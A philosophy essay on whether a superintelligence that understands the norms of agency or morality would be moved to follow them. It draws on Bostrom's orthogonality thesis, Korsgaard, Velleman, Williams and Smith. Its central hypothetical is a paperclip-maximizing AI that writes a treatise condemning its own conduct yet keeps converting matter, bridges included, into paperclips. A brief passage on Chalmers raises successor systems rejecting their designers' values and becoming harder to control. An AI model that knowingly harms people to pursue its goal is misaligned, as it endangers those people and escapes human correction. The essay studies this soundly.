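# Knowing the norms of agency and being moved by them in superintelligent agents

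## The question and the distinctions it needs

Norms of agency are standards of action that bind an agent simply because it is an agent, whatever else it is or wants. Not all philosophers believe such norms exist. Those who do often start with the norm that one should take the means to one's ends, and the more ambitious go on to try to derive morality. Most of this work is about human agents. A superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, would presumably understand such norms at least as well as philosophers do. The question is whether understanding them would give it any motivation to follow them.

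Suppose a superintelligence wants only to maximize the number of paperclips. Someone asks it what agency requires of an agent like itself, and it writes a flawless treatise that states the norms, explains why they bind every agent, answers objections and works through cases no human had considered. One of those cases is its own, and the chapter on it shows that an agent in its position ought to stop turning the surrounding matter into paperclips. After writing that chapter, it goes on making them. What, if anything, has gone wrong in the superintelligence?

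In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) describes a similar machine. He allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, and still have no motive to act on its answers. Dung's machine is an expert on morality, which may not be the same subject as agency, the topic of the treatise.

There are several possible diagnoses. The machine may have only learned to produce the right sentences. It may understand perfectly and want something else, in which case nothing has gone wrong in it, even if the outcome is bad for everyone around it. It may be failing as an agent, in the way that a house with a leaking roof fails as a house. Or the treatise may be mistaken, because no norm of the kind it describes applies to a thing that wants only paperclips.

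### Four claims that come apart

To choose among these diagnoses one has to separate four claims about an agent and a norm.

1. The norm binds the agent: it applies, whether or not the agent knows or cares.
2. The agent grasps the norm: it can say correctly what the norm requires and why, in old cases and in new ones.
3. The norm moves the agent: the agent has some motivation to do what the norm requires because the norm requires it.
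4. The agent complies: it does what the norm requires.

A norm can bind someone who doesn't realize that it applies to them. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that his bottle contains petrol. The man thinks he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, but Williams says he has none. Williams adds that people can have reasons they don't know about, because they are unaware of a fact that would move them if they knew it. For example, this man has a reason to put the bottle down.

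Grasping a norm without being motivated by it is harder to illustrate, because philosophers dispute whether this ever occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes two people who believe that contributing to famine relief is a duty. One writes a cheque to Oxfam and the other feels no inclination to act. Some philosophers accept that the two share this belief and differ only in motivation. Others reply that the two must differ in some further belief, or that a stronger motive has overwhelmed the second person's sense of duty.

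Nobody disputes that people can be motivated to follow a norm and still not follow it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation* gives the example of someone who believes she should drive a friend to the airport and feels some pull to do it, but tells the friend that she has prior commitments. People can also follow a norm without being moved by the norm itself, like a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheated customers would tell others. A superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips might likewise follow many norms, but only for as long as following them helped it make paperclips.

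The treatise case stipulates that the machine grasps the norms and does not comply with them. It leaves open whether the norms bind the machine and whether they move it. If they do bind it, the machine commits a normative error, which is a failure to do what a binding norm requires, whether from ignorance, lack of motivation or poor execution. Ignorance is not the cause here, and the norms might move the machine a little. The Stanford entry reports that philosophers who tie moral judgement to motivation now accept that other desires can outweigh the motivation and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. So an argument that the machine must have some motivation to follow the norms would not show that it will comply.

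The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, draws similar lines within Kant's ethics. She distinguishes what the moral law requires, whether it binds us, and how it could move us. She also thinks that if an imperative binds us and we are aware that it does, it is thereby capable of motivating us. An agent with this awareness may still not be moved, since it can have a capacity and fail to exercise it.

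The definition of grasp above requires correct answers and correct explanations, but deliberately leaves out any feeling for their importance. Some philosophers will object that a creature wholly unmoved by a norm has not fully understood it. They may be right, but that needs to be shown by argument. If the definition included motivation, it would rule out the treatise case by stipulation, and we would learn nothing about superintelligence.

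### What Bostrom means by intelligence

The usual reason for thinking that a highly intelligent agent could have a goal as silly as making paperclips is the orthogonality thesis. Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed it in *The Superintelligent Will*, and it holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The paperclip maker may also seek steel and electricity, but these are subgoals, and it will drop either one if it learns that it no longer helps. Bostrom's other examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

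Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to whatever goals one has. He notes that some philosophers mean more than this by "rationality". He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, the man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning, and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

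One can accept the orthogonality thesis and still think that something has gone badly wrong in the paperclip maker, because Bostrom allows that there may be norms a very capable system fails to meet. He denies only that this failure would make the system less capable.

The words "more or less" qualify the thesis and so limit how much it can prove. Bostrom grants that a very simple mind might have no room for complicated motives, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore treats the thesis as a guide to what one should typically expect to be possible. It distinguishes a strong reading, on which more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any given environment, from a weak reading, on which for more or less any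 pairing there is some environment where it is possible.

The other qualification is that the thesis concerns possibility. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. It also does not establish how often the methods people actually use to build such systems would produce a paperclip maker. He defends the thesis in several ways, one of which relies on Hume's view that belief alone cannot motivate, but none of these defences is meant to estimate that frequency.

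### Standards that come from what a thing is

The treatise claims that its norms bind every agent. The most developed account of how a norm could do that uses the idea of a constitutive standard, which applies to a thing because of what the thing is. Korsgaard's example is a house, and Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, presents it as a way to end a series of questions. Suppose a builder asks why her house needs a roof. The answer is that without one nobody could live in it and stay dry. If she then asks why a house should shelter anybody, no further reason can be given, because giving shelter is what makes a thing a house, and anyone who still wants a reason has not understood the word.

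Other standards do not stop the questions in this way. A house painted fluorescent purple may be bad by the standards of taste, but its owner can sensibly ask why he should care about taste. Korsgaard reserves the word "defect" for failure to meet the constitutive standard.

Constitutivism applies the idea to action, holding that some norms of action bind every agent because they follow from what agency is. Korsgaard's version includes both the means-end norm and Kant's categorical imperative, which she derives from the claim that in acting an agent makes itself into a unified agent. She adds that a thing must meet its constitutive standard at least to some extent to be that kind of thing at all, which is why a hovel is still a house but a heap of bricks is not. Similarly, defective action meets the standards of agency poorly but is still action.

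Moving from houses to agents raises an obvious worry. Luca Ferrero, writing on moral constitutivism in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020), points out that the nature of a knife settles what counts as a good knife without giving anyone a reason to do anything about knives. Someone might have excellent reason to destroy a perfect knife that is about to be used as a weapon. Likewise, the rules of chess have authority over people who are playing chess, but they can always stop playing. Constitutivists reply that agency is different because we cannot opt out of it. Whether that reply succeeds is controversial. The paperclip maker is a good test of it, because it could agree that it scores badly as an agent and ask, as the owner of the purple house did, why it should care.

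### Two views called internalism

Much of the relevant philosophy is labelled "internalism", but the label covers at least two largely unrelated views. Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, lists them as separate debates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) calls them quite different issues.

Motivational internalism holds that a sincere judgement that one ought to act necessarily brings some motivation to act. Many internalists accept only a conditional version, which adds "if one is rational" or a similar condition. Motivational externalists hold that such a judgement motivates only with the help of a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right. The two camps argue mostly about the amoralist, someone who understands moral requirements and is wholly unmoved by them. Externalists think such a person is possible, while internalists tend to say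 that the supposed amoralist is insincere or irrational, or has not mastered the concepts.

Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. He counts loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as motives, as well as desires. In his example, taken from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and he has no motive from which sound deliberation would lead him to enlist. His family can still say that there is a reason for him to enlist, but Williams finds it very plausible that all statements of this kind are false.

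The two views bear on the treatise at different points. If motivational internalism is true and the machine sincerely judges that it ought to stop, then it has some motivation to stop. If Williams is right, and no deliberation leads from paperclips to the norms of agency, then the machine has no reason to stop and the treatise is wrong to say that it has. Motivational internalism would close the gap between grasp and motivation, while Williams's view puts in doubt whether the norms bind the machine in the first place. (Williams himself declines to assume that "ought" and "has a reason" are equivalent, so a norm might bind an agent without giving it a reason. It is not clear how much force such a norm would have.)

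One can also hold both views. Williams grants that believing that something is a reason plausibly brings motivation, as long as this allows for weakness of will.

### Norms of agency and moral norms

The treatise case depends on the large assumption that the norms of agency condemn making paperclips. Korsgaard thinks that morality follows from the nature of agency. Other constitutivists in Ferrero's survey derive something weaker, such as constraints on which practical norms are acceptable, or a pressure towards a moral way of life. If agency requires only taking the means to one's ends, the paperclip maker is a model agent, and an accurate treatise on the norms of agency would not condemn it.

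Most of the literature on knowing and caring concerns morality. The Stanford entry on moral motivation says that judgements about what is good for us or what it is rational to do also tend to move us, but that the moral case has received far more attention, perhaps because morality so often seems to conflict with self-interest. Dung's paper is about moral goals, and the amoralist is by definition indifferent to morality.

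Arguments about moral norms may not hold for norms of agency. It is easier to picture an amoralist, who cares nothing for morality, running a profitable business than to picture someone who is indifferent to taking the means to any of her ends, because it is hard to see what the second person would do. So even if amoralists exist, that does not show that an agent could be unmoved by every norm of agency. Likewise, showing that every agent must be moved by the means-end norm would not settle whether every agent must care what happens to other people.

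### Four positions

Constitutivists like Korsgaard hold that anyone trying to act is thereby trying to conform to the norms of agency, as Garnett summarises her *Self-Constitution*. On this view, if the paperclip maker acts at all, it is already trying to meet those norms and is doing it badly. Motivational internalists hold that if the machine sincerely judges that it ought to stop, it has some motivation to stop, at least if it is rational. Motivational externalists hold that the machine may sincerely believe everything in its treatise and still not be motivated by it, because it lacks a relevant desire. Writers on AI risk describe this as knowing but not caring. Some philosophers suspect that understanding and good motivation develop together, as Peter Railton does in a passage that Dung quotes. If so, the paperclip maker is possible, but a process that produces such understanding would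 be unlikely to produce an agent with its motives.

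## The case that every agent is already moved by the standards of agency

Constitutivists think every agent is trying to meet the norms of agency before it has given them any thought, because trying to meet them is part of what acting is. If they are right, the paperclip maker had a motive to meet these norms before it started writing its treatise, so the treatise does not need to supply one. Korsgaard and J. David Velleman have each worked out what this motive might be, and they disagree about how much it requires of an agent.

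### Korsgaard's derivation

Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, compares two models of the mind by how well they explain the difference between doing something and having something happen inside you. In the "Combat Model", which she finds in Hume, reason and passion are separate forces that compete for control. In the "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs, and a movement counts as an action when it comes from the person as a whole. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, compares this to politics. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, that is one person's opinion, but if the Minister of Foreign Affairs does, Canada has demanded it, because its constitution gives the minister that role. In the same way, a desire that moves your body directly is only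 a force at work in you, but when you consider the desire and endorse it, you act.

Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution* (2009) builds on this model in four steps.

1. Action is self-determination. To act is to make yourself the cause of some end. You have to be a cause, so you must take means that work, as the hypothetical imperative requires. The cause also has to be you, which excludes cases where an impulse produces the movement while you look on.
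2. The agent must stand over its incentives as a whole. Suppose you want to do A and want to do B, cannot do both, and choose A on some principle. If that principle were just a third force that happened to push in A's direction, you would still be a spectator. So you have to regard the principle as expressing you.
3. Nobody can will something for one case only. Someone who acted on a desire with no implication for any other case, however similar, would have nothing to distinguish him from the desire of the moment. He would be "a mere heap" of impulses. He might try to keep himself separate by thinking "I am the one who acts on that incentive", but Korsgaard replies that "that incentive" can only mean the one he is acting on now, so the thought is empty.
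4. The agent therefore wills universal laws. In willing an act for the sake of an end, it takes the end to be a reason for that act whenever the relevant circumstances recur. This is the categorical imperative, the principle of acting only on policies that one can will as laws. Korsgaard calls such laws "provisionally universal", since an agent may revise one when an unforeseen case turns up.

Garnett doubts the second and third steps. A person can identify with a higher-order desire, such as the desire to act on her love for someone, as fully as with any principle. Korsgaard could reply that once this person steps back, she will see the higher-order desire as one more force inside her, but the person can step back from a principle too. Garnett also borrows Harry Frankfurt's case of a mother who concludes that the balance of reasons favours giving up her child for adoption, then finds she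 cannot sign the papers. She wants to act on her love for this child now, and has no view about what other mothers should do or what she should do about another child. It would be strange to deny that she is an agent. Korsgaard's point about "that incentive" does not answer this case, because the mother can know exactly what kind of desire she has and still want to act on only this instance of it.

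So the derivation has some problems even before it gets to morality. They matter less for the paperclip maker than one might expect, because it applies one policy everywhere rather than acting on passing impulses.

### Why doubt about the standard is idle

Even if the four steps work, someone could still ask why she should care about the standards they establish. Korsgaard thinks constitutive standards meet this kind of challenge "with ease" (quoted in Pauer-Studer 2017, *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*). She compares them to the rules of logic. Someone who rejected outright the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" would have a jumble of unconnected beliefs, not a rival way of thinking. She would have no working mind and could not even argue for her rejection. Similarly, someone who resolves to ignore the principles of practical reason is making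 a choice, and so is already relying on them. Refusing to choose doesn't avoid this, because it is also a choice.

Korsgaard extends the point to doubts about whether we are agents at all. In her example, a device in your brain determines everything you think today, including your decisions. You decide to work, then realise that the device made you decide that. You rebel and decide to go shopping, then realise that the device must have caused that too. Trying to outguess the device will never tell you what to do, so you have to ignore it and choose as if you were free. A superintelligence might be in this position permanently, because it could have a complete record of the program that will produce its next decision and would still have to make that decision.

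These arguments address beings that are already acting, and David Enoch has objected that a being might be content to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the constitutive aims. Korsgaard's argument still has force for anyone who is deliberating, because a sceptic needs the principles to do anything with her doubt.

Kant did not go this far. Korsgaard quotes a footnote in which he describes "the most rational being of this world", which calculates how to get the greatest sum of whatever it is inclined towards and never suspects that there is a moral law. Apart from the treatise, this being is very nearly the paperclip maker. Kant could allow for it because he thought that the motive for taking the means comes from desire for the end. For example, you exercise because you want to be healthy.

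Korsgaard thinks he was wrong about this. Wanting to be healthy may cause you to want to exercise, but it gives you a reason to exercise only if you will to be healthy, that is, set yourself to bring it about. The requirement to take the means to the ends you will does not depend on any particular desire. It applies to every rational being, just as the categorical imperative does, and both come from what it is to act as a cause. If she is right, nothing can be fully subject to the instrumental norm and exempt from the categorical imperative. This is the strongest reply a constitutivist can give to someone who thinks of a superintelligence as a pure means-end reasoner. She admits, however, that Kant still had to prove that the principles an agent ought to give itself are ones it would take to be laws for anyone in its circumstances. She also says that rational thoughts must somehow make an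 action appear attractive, and that more work is needed to explain how.

### Velleman's constitutive aim

Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, explains how the motive works, starting from belief. Believing something, assuming it and imagining it all involve regarding it as true. We assume things for the sake of argument and imagine them for pleasure, but to believe something is to regard it as true in an attempt to get the truth right. The attempt need not be conscious, since the mechanisms that form and revise our beliefs may carry it out. So a novelist can want to believe that her book is good whether or not it is, and bad reviews will still affect what she believes.

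So evidence can sway someone who has no further desire for true beliefs. And if a person had no inclination at all to accept the truth on some topic, Velleman would say that he has no beliefs on that topic, rather than irrational ones. Similarly, an adult who wants to lose at chess to a sensitive eight-year-old must still pursue the object of the game, however feebly. If he starts moving pieces aimlessly, he has stopped playing, and reasons for sacrificing a pawn no longer apply to him.

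Velleman thinks action also has an aim of its own. Suppose a child knocks a glass off the table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you know what is happening. That movement has a goal, but he does not count it as a full-blooded action. Now suppose an older child picks up the glass, smirks and calls "Here, catch!" You make the same movement, and this time it is an action. In the first case you discover what your hand is doing by observing it, whereas in the second your accepting that you are going to catch the glass brings the catch about.

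Velleman proposes that agents have an inclination to be in conscious control of their behaviour, which would explain how accepting that you will do something could make you do it. This inclination keeps you from acting on your other motives until you have settled what you are going to do, and then adds to your motivation to do it. In the 1996 paper he calls the object of this inclination autonomy. In a 2009 book he calls the aim of action intelligibility. On this view, an agent tries to do what makes sense to it given its motives and beliefs, much as an improvising actor tries to do what would make sense for his character.

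This gives Velleman an answer to Williams, with whom he agrees that a reason applies only to someone with an inclination it can engage. For Velleman, that inclination is the one that makes a creature an agent, so reasons for acting apply to all agents, whatever else they want. An agent does not have to learn the standard and then find a reason to care about it, any more than a believer has to find a reason to let evidence count.

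An agent pursues the aim while pursuing whatever else it wants. Velleman insists that the aim is neither an end the agent has in view nor the sum of its ends, so it is also not a final goal in Bostrom's sense. One can therefore accept both Velleman's whole theory and the orthogonality thesis.

Paul Katsafanas develops a third version, drawing on Nietzsche, in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). He argues that reflective agents aim at actions they would still approve of if they knew more about the motives behind them. He adds that human action also aims at meeting and overcoming resistance, because it springs from drives, which seek activity more than any finished result. A paperclip maker might approve of its motives even more because it knows exactly where they came from. A machine that prefers more paperclips to fewer may also have no drives in this sense, and would take the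 easiest route rather than seek resistance.

### What follows for the paperclip maker

If Korsgaard's first four steps are right, a paperclip maker that acts at all has some general principle of choice and is trying to follow it. It would care if it discovered that one of its choices contradicted the rest. But "do whatever makes the most paperclips" is a general principle. Korsgaard herself allows that a man who always does what he feels like doing, simply because he feels like it, is acting on a universal principle, and by that test the paperclip maker also meets the requirement.

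On Velleman's account, the paperclip maker is even better placed to meet the standards of agency. It can reason that it wants more paperclips, that melting down a bridge would yield more, and that it will therefore melt down the bridge. It knows what it is doing and why, and acts because of that knowledge. A machine with a single goal and an accurate picture of its own workings would make more sense to itself than most humans do. Velleman also rejects the ancient doctrine that every action aims at something the agent sees as good, because it rules out perverse agents such as Milton's Satan, who makes evil his good. So Velleman should expect the constitutive aim to move the paperclip maker, and the paperclip maker to fulfil that aim very well while still melting down the bridge.

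Another possibility is that the machine is not an agent. Velleman remarks that even a robot can control whether its hand moves, but an autonomous agent also controls which motive the movement comes from, such as a wish to save a glass. A 2015 post on the Oxford University Press blog argues that even if rational agents converge on the same values, only those with conscious goals, plans and values would do so. A "myopic machine" could lack these and still be extremely efficient at changing its surroundings to suit its desires. Reasons for acting would then no more apply to it than reasons for sacrificing a pawn apply to someone who is not playing chess, and the humans in its way would be no safer.

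The machine that wrote the treatise is harder to dismiss as a non-agent, because it describes its own conduct accurately and explains what is wrong with it. But Velleman would ask whether this self-description guides what the machine does or only records it, as you might observe your own hand catching the glass.

### From agency to other people

The norms of agency can condemn the paperclip maker only if they include something about how to treat others. Korsgaard recognises that the categorical imperative, as she has derived it, includes nothing of this kind, and she distinguishes it from what she calls the moral law, the principle of acting only on policies that all rational beings could act on together in a workable cooperative system. Suppose you and I want the same object. I think I have a reason to shoot you for it, and I grant that you have an equally good reason to shoot me. I have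 universalised my reason consistently, and I conclude that I had better shoot first. To block this conclusion, Korsgaard has to show that reasons are public, so that your reasons have force for me as well.

Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, reconstructs Korsgaard's argument. When two people act together, each has to treat the other's reasons as bearing on what she herself should do. You might avoid this by never acting with anyone else, but you cannot avoid dealing with your future self. Korsgaard's example is Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, a socialist who expects to inherit large estates and to grow more conservative. He signs a contract that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. Korsgaard says that he is at war with himself, because he treats his future reasons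 as mere obstacles. She thinks it makes no sense to ask whether he could make peace with his future self and still disregard everyone else, because what counts as his own self is not settled until he acts.

Walden is not persuaded. He imagines homesteaders who have each just begun building a house on a prairie with no property lines. One suggests putting up a duplex together. The other can say he would rather work on his own house, even though he has barely started it and has not decided its shape. In the same way, people can decline to merge their agency with someone else's. Walden also compares the argument to the puzzle about baldness. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, but a man with a quarter of a million hairs is not bald. Likewise, the lack of a sharp line around those I must respect does not show that I must respect everyone.

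Garnett attacks the example itself. If the nobleman thought only that each nobleman owes his land to his own serfs, he could, without relying on public reasons, condemn his future self for keeping the estates.

These objections look decisive against the argument as it stands, and the paperclip maker poses a further problem for Korsgaard. Unlike the nobleman, it is not in conflict with its future self, because it expects to want paperclips tomorrow and is glad to leave itself plenty of steel. It can be perfectly unified over time without ever treating a human purpose as a reason.

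Velleman defends a weaker view, which he calls "Kinda Kantian". He claims only that the aim of understanding ourselves pushes us towards something like morality. People who deal with one another can more easily make sense of what they are doing if they share values, avoid deception and make few private exceptions. Walden replies that this push depends on human psychology and culture, which could have been different. It also extends only to those who take part in the interactions that help me understand myself, and even then it gives me a reason to "ape respect" rather than to respect them. Velleman has since retreated even from this claim, because he thinks agency varies too much between societies. Walden concedes that a defender could say nothing stronger is available. But a superintelligence might understand itself very well without our help, in which case the push would be weak or absent.

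Walden thinks both philosophers go wrong by starting from an agent who could exist alone. He argues that having beliefs and intentions requires being interpretable by a fully informed observer, and he hopes to get from there to a duty of respect. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, also explores the idea that agency is essentially social. Walden admits that interpretability does not by itself require an agent to treat its interpreters in any particular way, so he needs a further argument about reflective agents. The paperclip maker is about as easy to interpret as a mind could be, so Walden's case that it has a duty of respect depends entirely on that further argument.

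### The price of a stronger standard

Means-end coherence is the easiest norm to defend as one that moves every agent, but the paperclip maker satisfies it without protecting anyone. Velleman's aim of conscious control also requires some self-knowledge that guides behaviour, but anything that plans and monitors what it does plausibly has that aim. Korsgaard's requirement to will universally adds only that the agent must have policies. Respect for persons would protect us, but of these norms it has the least support as one that already moves every agent.

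Garnett argues that Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses, so unity does not lead from the weaker standards of agency to the stronger ones. In the first sense, an agent is unified if it has any principle of choice that lets it act as a whole. In the second, some principles unify an agent better than others, and the moral law does so best. Showing that agency requires the first kind of unity does not show that it requires the second. Similarly, even if houses need unity, it does not follow that Frank Gehry's house in Santa Monica, which he designed so that its parts clash, is defective.

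So the more a standard demands, the less plausible it is that every agent cares about it. This is not a law of logic, because a few simple axioms can have surprising theorems. Korsgaard hopes that respect for persons follows from norms that nobody can help trying to meet, though nobody has produced the derivation. If it did follow, intelligence would matter a great deal, because an agent moved by the simple norm might fail to act on its remote consequences only for lack of understanding the proof, which a superintelligence could understand. And if the treatise really does derive the wrongness of making paperclips from what the machine is already trying to do, a constitutivist should say that the machine feels some pull to stop.

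In *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's earlier lectures, Gibbard (1999) imagines an ideally coherent Caligula whose sole aim is to maximise the suffering of others. This Caligula makes no mistakes of fact or logic, and his plans are fully consistent. If the norms of agency require only coherence, he violates none of them.

Korsgaard would deny that Caligula is fully coherent. In those lectures she argued that anyone who values anything must value his own humanity as the source of that value, and must then value humanity in others. But Caligula can want people to suffer without supposing that his own humanity makes their suffering worthwhile, and a paperclip maker needs that thought even less. Sharon Street, who holds that an agent's reasons depend on what it values, accepts that a fully coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. She argues that he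 would be so unlike any real human being that we should not trust our intuitions about him. This is a fair reply about people, but it is much less comforting about machines, because engineers might build something that strange.

### If Kant is right about values

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered what this dispute between Hume and Kant would mean for machines that design more intelligent successors. If Hume is right, a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. If Kant is right and some values are more rational than others, a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational.

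Chalmers saw this as both good and bad news, because the later systems might have better values than their designers gave them, but those values would also be harder to control. On Kant's own view, a fully rational being is fully moral, so morality might grow with intelligence, and the resulting superintelligence would presumably be benign.

Chalmers attached several qualifications to this. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant might also have meant a special sort of rationality that includes morality, which a highly intelligent system need not have. Korsgaard faces the same difficulty, because a superintelligence will surely have the kind of rationality that consists in choosing good means, but it would need the richer kind to be safe. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but said he could not be certain. He thought engineers could clearly build at least limited systems whose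 goals are independent of their reasoning, but he did not find it at all obvious that every AI, or the human mind, works that way.

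## The case that judging one ought to act brings motivation

Motivational internalists hold that the motive comes from the judgement that one ought to act, not from acting itself. Their claim applies to the paperclip maker once it concludes in its treatise that it ought to stop making paperclips, so they need not explain what it wanted when it began writing.

### How strong the claim is

Internalists disagree about how tight the connection is. Two versions, which Dung distinguishes, matter most here.

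- **Strong internalism:** necessarily, if someone sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something, she has some motivation to do it.
- **Conditional internalism:** necessarily, if someone sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something, and she meets condition C, she has some motivation to do it. C might be that she is practically rational, or that she is psychologically normal.

An internalist of either kind can add that the motivation is defeasible, meaning that something else in the person can defeat it. "Strong" describes how reliably motivation accompanies the judgement, not how much motivation there is, so a strong internalist can think that moral judgements always move us, but usually only slightly.

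The conditional version is easier to believe, but it can become trivial. Michael Smith's version, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), holds that someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg, 2024) reports that Smith's examples of irrationality include weakness of will, apathy, addiction and depression. *How moral knowledge motivates* (Proctor, 2010) repeats a complaint that this list is open-ended. If "irrational" covers anything that might stop a judgement from motivating, then Smith has said only that people are motivated unless something about them prevents it. Externalists can agree, because what prevents it might be the lack of a desire to be moral.

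So a conditional internalist has to say what condition C is without mentioning motivation, and anyone who applies the view to a superintelligence has to ask whether it would meet C. If C means being psychologically normal by human standards, the paperclip maker plainly does not meet it.

### When people change their minds

The best-known argument for internalism is also Smith's, and it concerns people who change their moral views. Suppose you have always voted for the libertarians, but a friend persuades you that voting for the social democrats is right, and you now want to vote for them. Smith observes that in good and strong-willed people motivation reliably follows judgement. An internalist can explain this easily, because in a rational person the new judgement brings the new motivation. An externalist has to explain the new motivation by a desire you already had, which can't be your desire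 to vote libertarian. Smith thinks the only remaining candidate is a general desire to do whatever is right.

Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains this desire with an example from Quine. "I want a sloop" can mean that I want a particular sloop, or that I want some sloop or other. Philosophers call the first desire *de re* and the second *de dicto*. Similarly, you can care about particular things you believe to be right, such as being honest with your children, or you can want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

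Smith thinks that good people care in the first way, and that someone who cares only in the second way has made a fetish of morality. Proctor quotes James Dreier's comparison to a person with a peculiar desire to eat whatever is on someone else's list of foods. If "avocado" is written on the list, he wants avocado, even though he can't stand avocados. According to Smith, externalists think that good people relate to honesty and justice in this way. Smith also imagines a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who wants to save his wife only because he believes that this is right and wants to do what is right. Smith says that such a man has "one thought too many", a phrase he borrows from Bernard Williams, and the man's wife could fairly hope for more direct concern for her.

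Externalists have good replies to both parts of the argument. On the reliable change of motive, Lillehammer points out that they accept that moral beliefs can cause desires directly, and deny only that a person must be irrational when this doesn't happen. The reliability Smith observes may also just reflect how we use the words "good" and "strong-willed", since we wouldn't apply them to someone whose motives didn't follow her moral judgements. Proctor reports another explanation from Russ Shafer-Landau, that moral education gives people broad desires, such as to see justice done or to help the worst off, and a new moral belief can connect with one of these. The former libertarian presumably wanted a fair society all along, and the friend changed her mind about which party would bring it about.

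In discussing the charge of fetishism, Lillehammer describes a woman who is tired of her husband and is tempted to have an affair with someone charming she meets at a party. She judges that it would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but at that moment she is indifferent to them. A standing desire not to do wrong stops her. In another of his cases, a father learns that his son is a murderer who will be executed if anyone informs the police. The father judges that he ought to inform them, and he does. It would be odd to insist that a good father must want, for its own sake, to send his son to his death. In both cases, the general desire to do right seems useful as a backup when the agent has no direct desire to do what is right.

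Alexander Miller adds that the same objection applies to Smith's own view. If a good person's motivation to be honest comes from her judgement that honesty is right, then it is still derivative, and she still has one thought too many. Smith responded by changing his objection, saying that externalists treat a good person's concern for honesty as a mere means to satisfying her desire to be moral. But externalists can reply that good people have many direct concerns and rely on the general desire to be moral when these are lacking.

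I think these replies defeat the argument as a proof of internalism. Even if it worked, it would not tell us much about the paperclip maker, because it is about what makes good and strong-willed people reliable, and the paperclip maker isn't assumed to be good. The desire to do right that Smith finds distasteful would also be welcome in a superintelligence if it led the machine to spare people's lives, even if that desire were a fetish. But if externalists are correct, somebody would have to give the machine that desire, because understanding morality would not produce it.

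Smith also offered an explanation of why a judgement should bring motivation, and it bears more directly on machines. As Strandberg explains it, judging that an act is right involves believing that you would want to do it if you were fully rational, which means having no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that fit together as well as possible. Suppose two people both believe this about keeping a promise, but only one wants to keep it. The other has a less coherent mind, because he lacks a desire that he believes he would have if his desires were fully coherent. He is less coherent even if that belief is false. We might expect a superintelligence to avoid this kind of incoherence.

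But the paperclip maker is incoherent in this way only if it believes that a fully rational version of itself would want to stop. On Smith's theory, that belief is true only if all possible fully rational agents would converge on the same basic desires, wherever they start. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now says that his attempt to show this failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who each take full account of the other's arguments. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would already have to know what is worth wanting. If philosophers this similar might not converge, we have little reason to expect a paperclip maker to converge with either of them. It could examine itself carefully and conclude that its fully coherent self would want paperclips even more consistently than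 it does now.

### Korsgaard on reasons and rational agents

Williams's view of reasons supports the opposite inference, that an agent who lacks the motivation to act also lacks a reason to. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, tries to block this inference. She distinguishes content scepticism, the doubt that reasoning can establish what we should do independently of our desires, from motivational scepticism, the doubt that such reasoning could move us to act. She argues that the second doubt depends on the first, because if reasoning can establish what we should do, facts about motivation cannot show that rational agents would be unable to act on its conclusions.

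Korsgaard, as Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, accepts that reasons must be capable of moving us, but only insofar as we are rational. Rage, grief or illness can stop a person from being moved by her reasons. Even means-end reasoning can fail in this way. Korsgaard imagines a being that can work out what causes what, and so identify the means to its ends, but is never moved to act by what it discovers. She calls such failures "true irrationality", and she thinks Hume could not allow for them, because he would have to say that the being did not really want the end. Being unmoved by a reason does not show that it isn't one, just as remaining unconvinced by a sound proof does not refute it.

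As Velleman puts it, Korsgaard shows that the link between reasons and motives may limit who counts as a rational agent, rather than what can count as a reason. If being rational includes an inclination to do what morality requires, then someone without this inclination still has moral reasons, and her insensitivity to them is a defect in her rationality.

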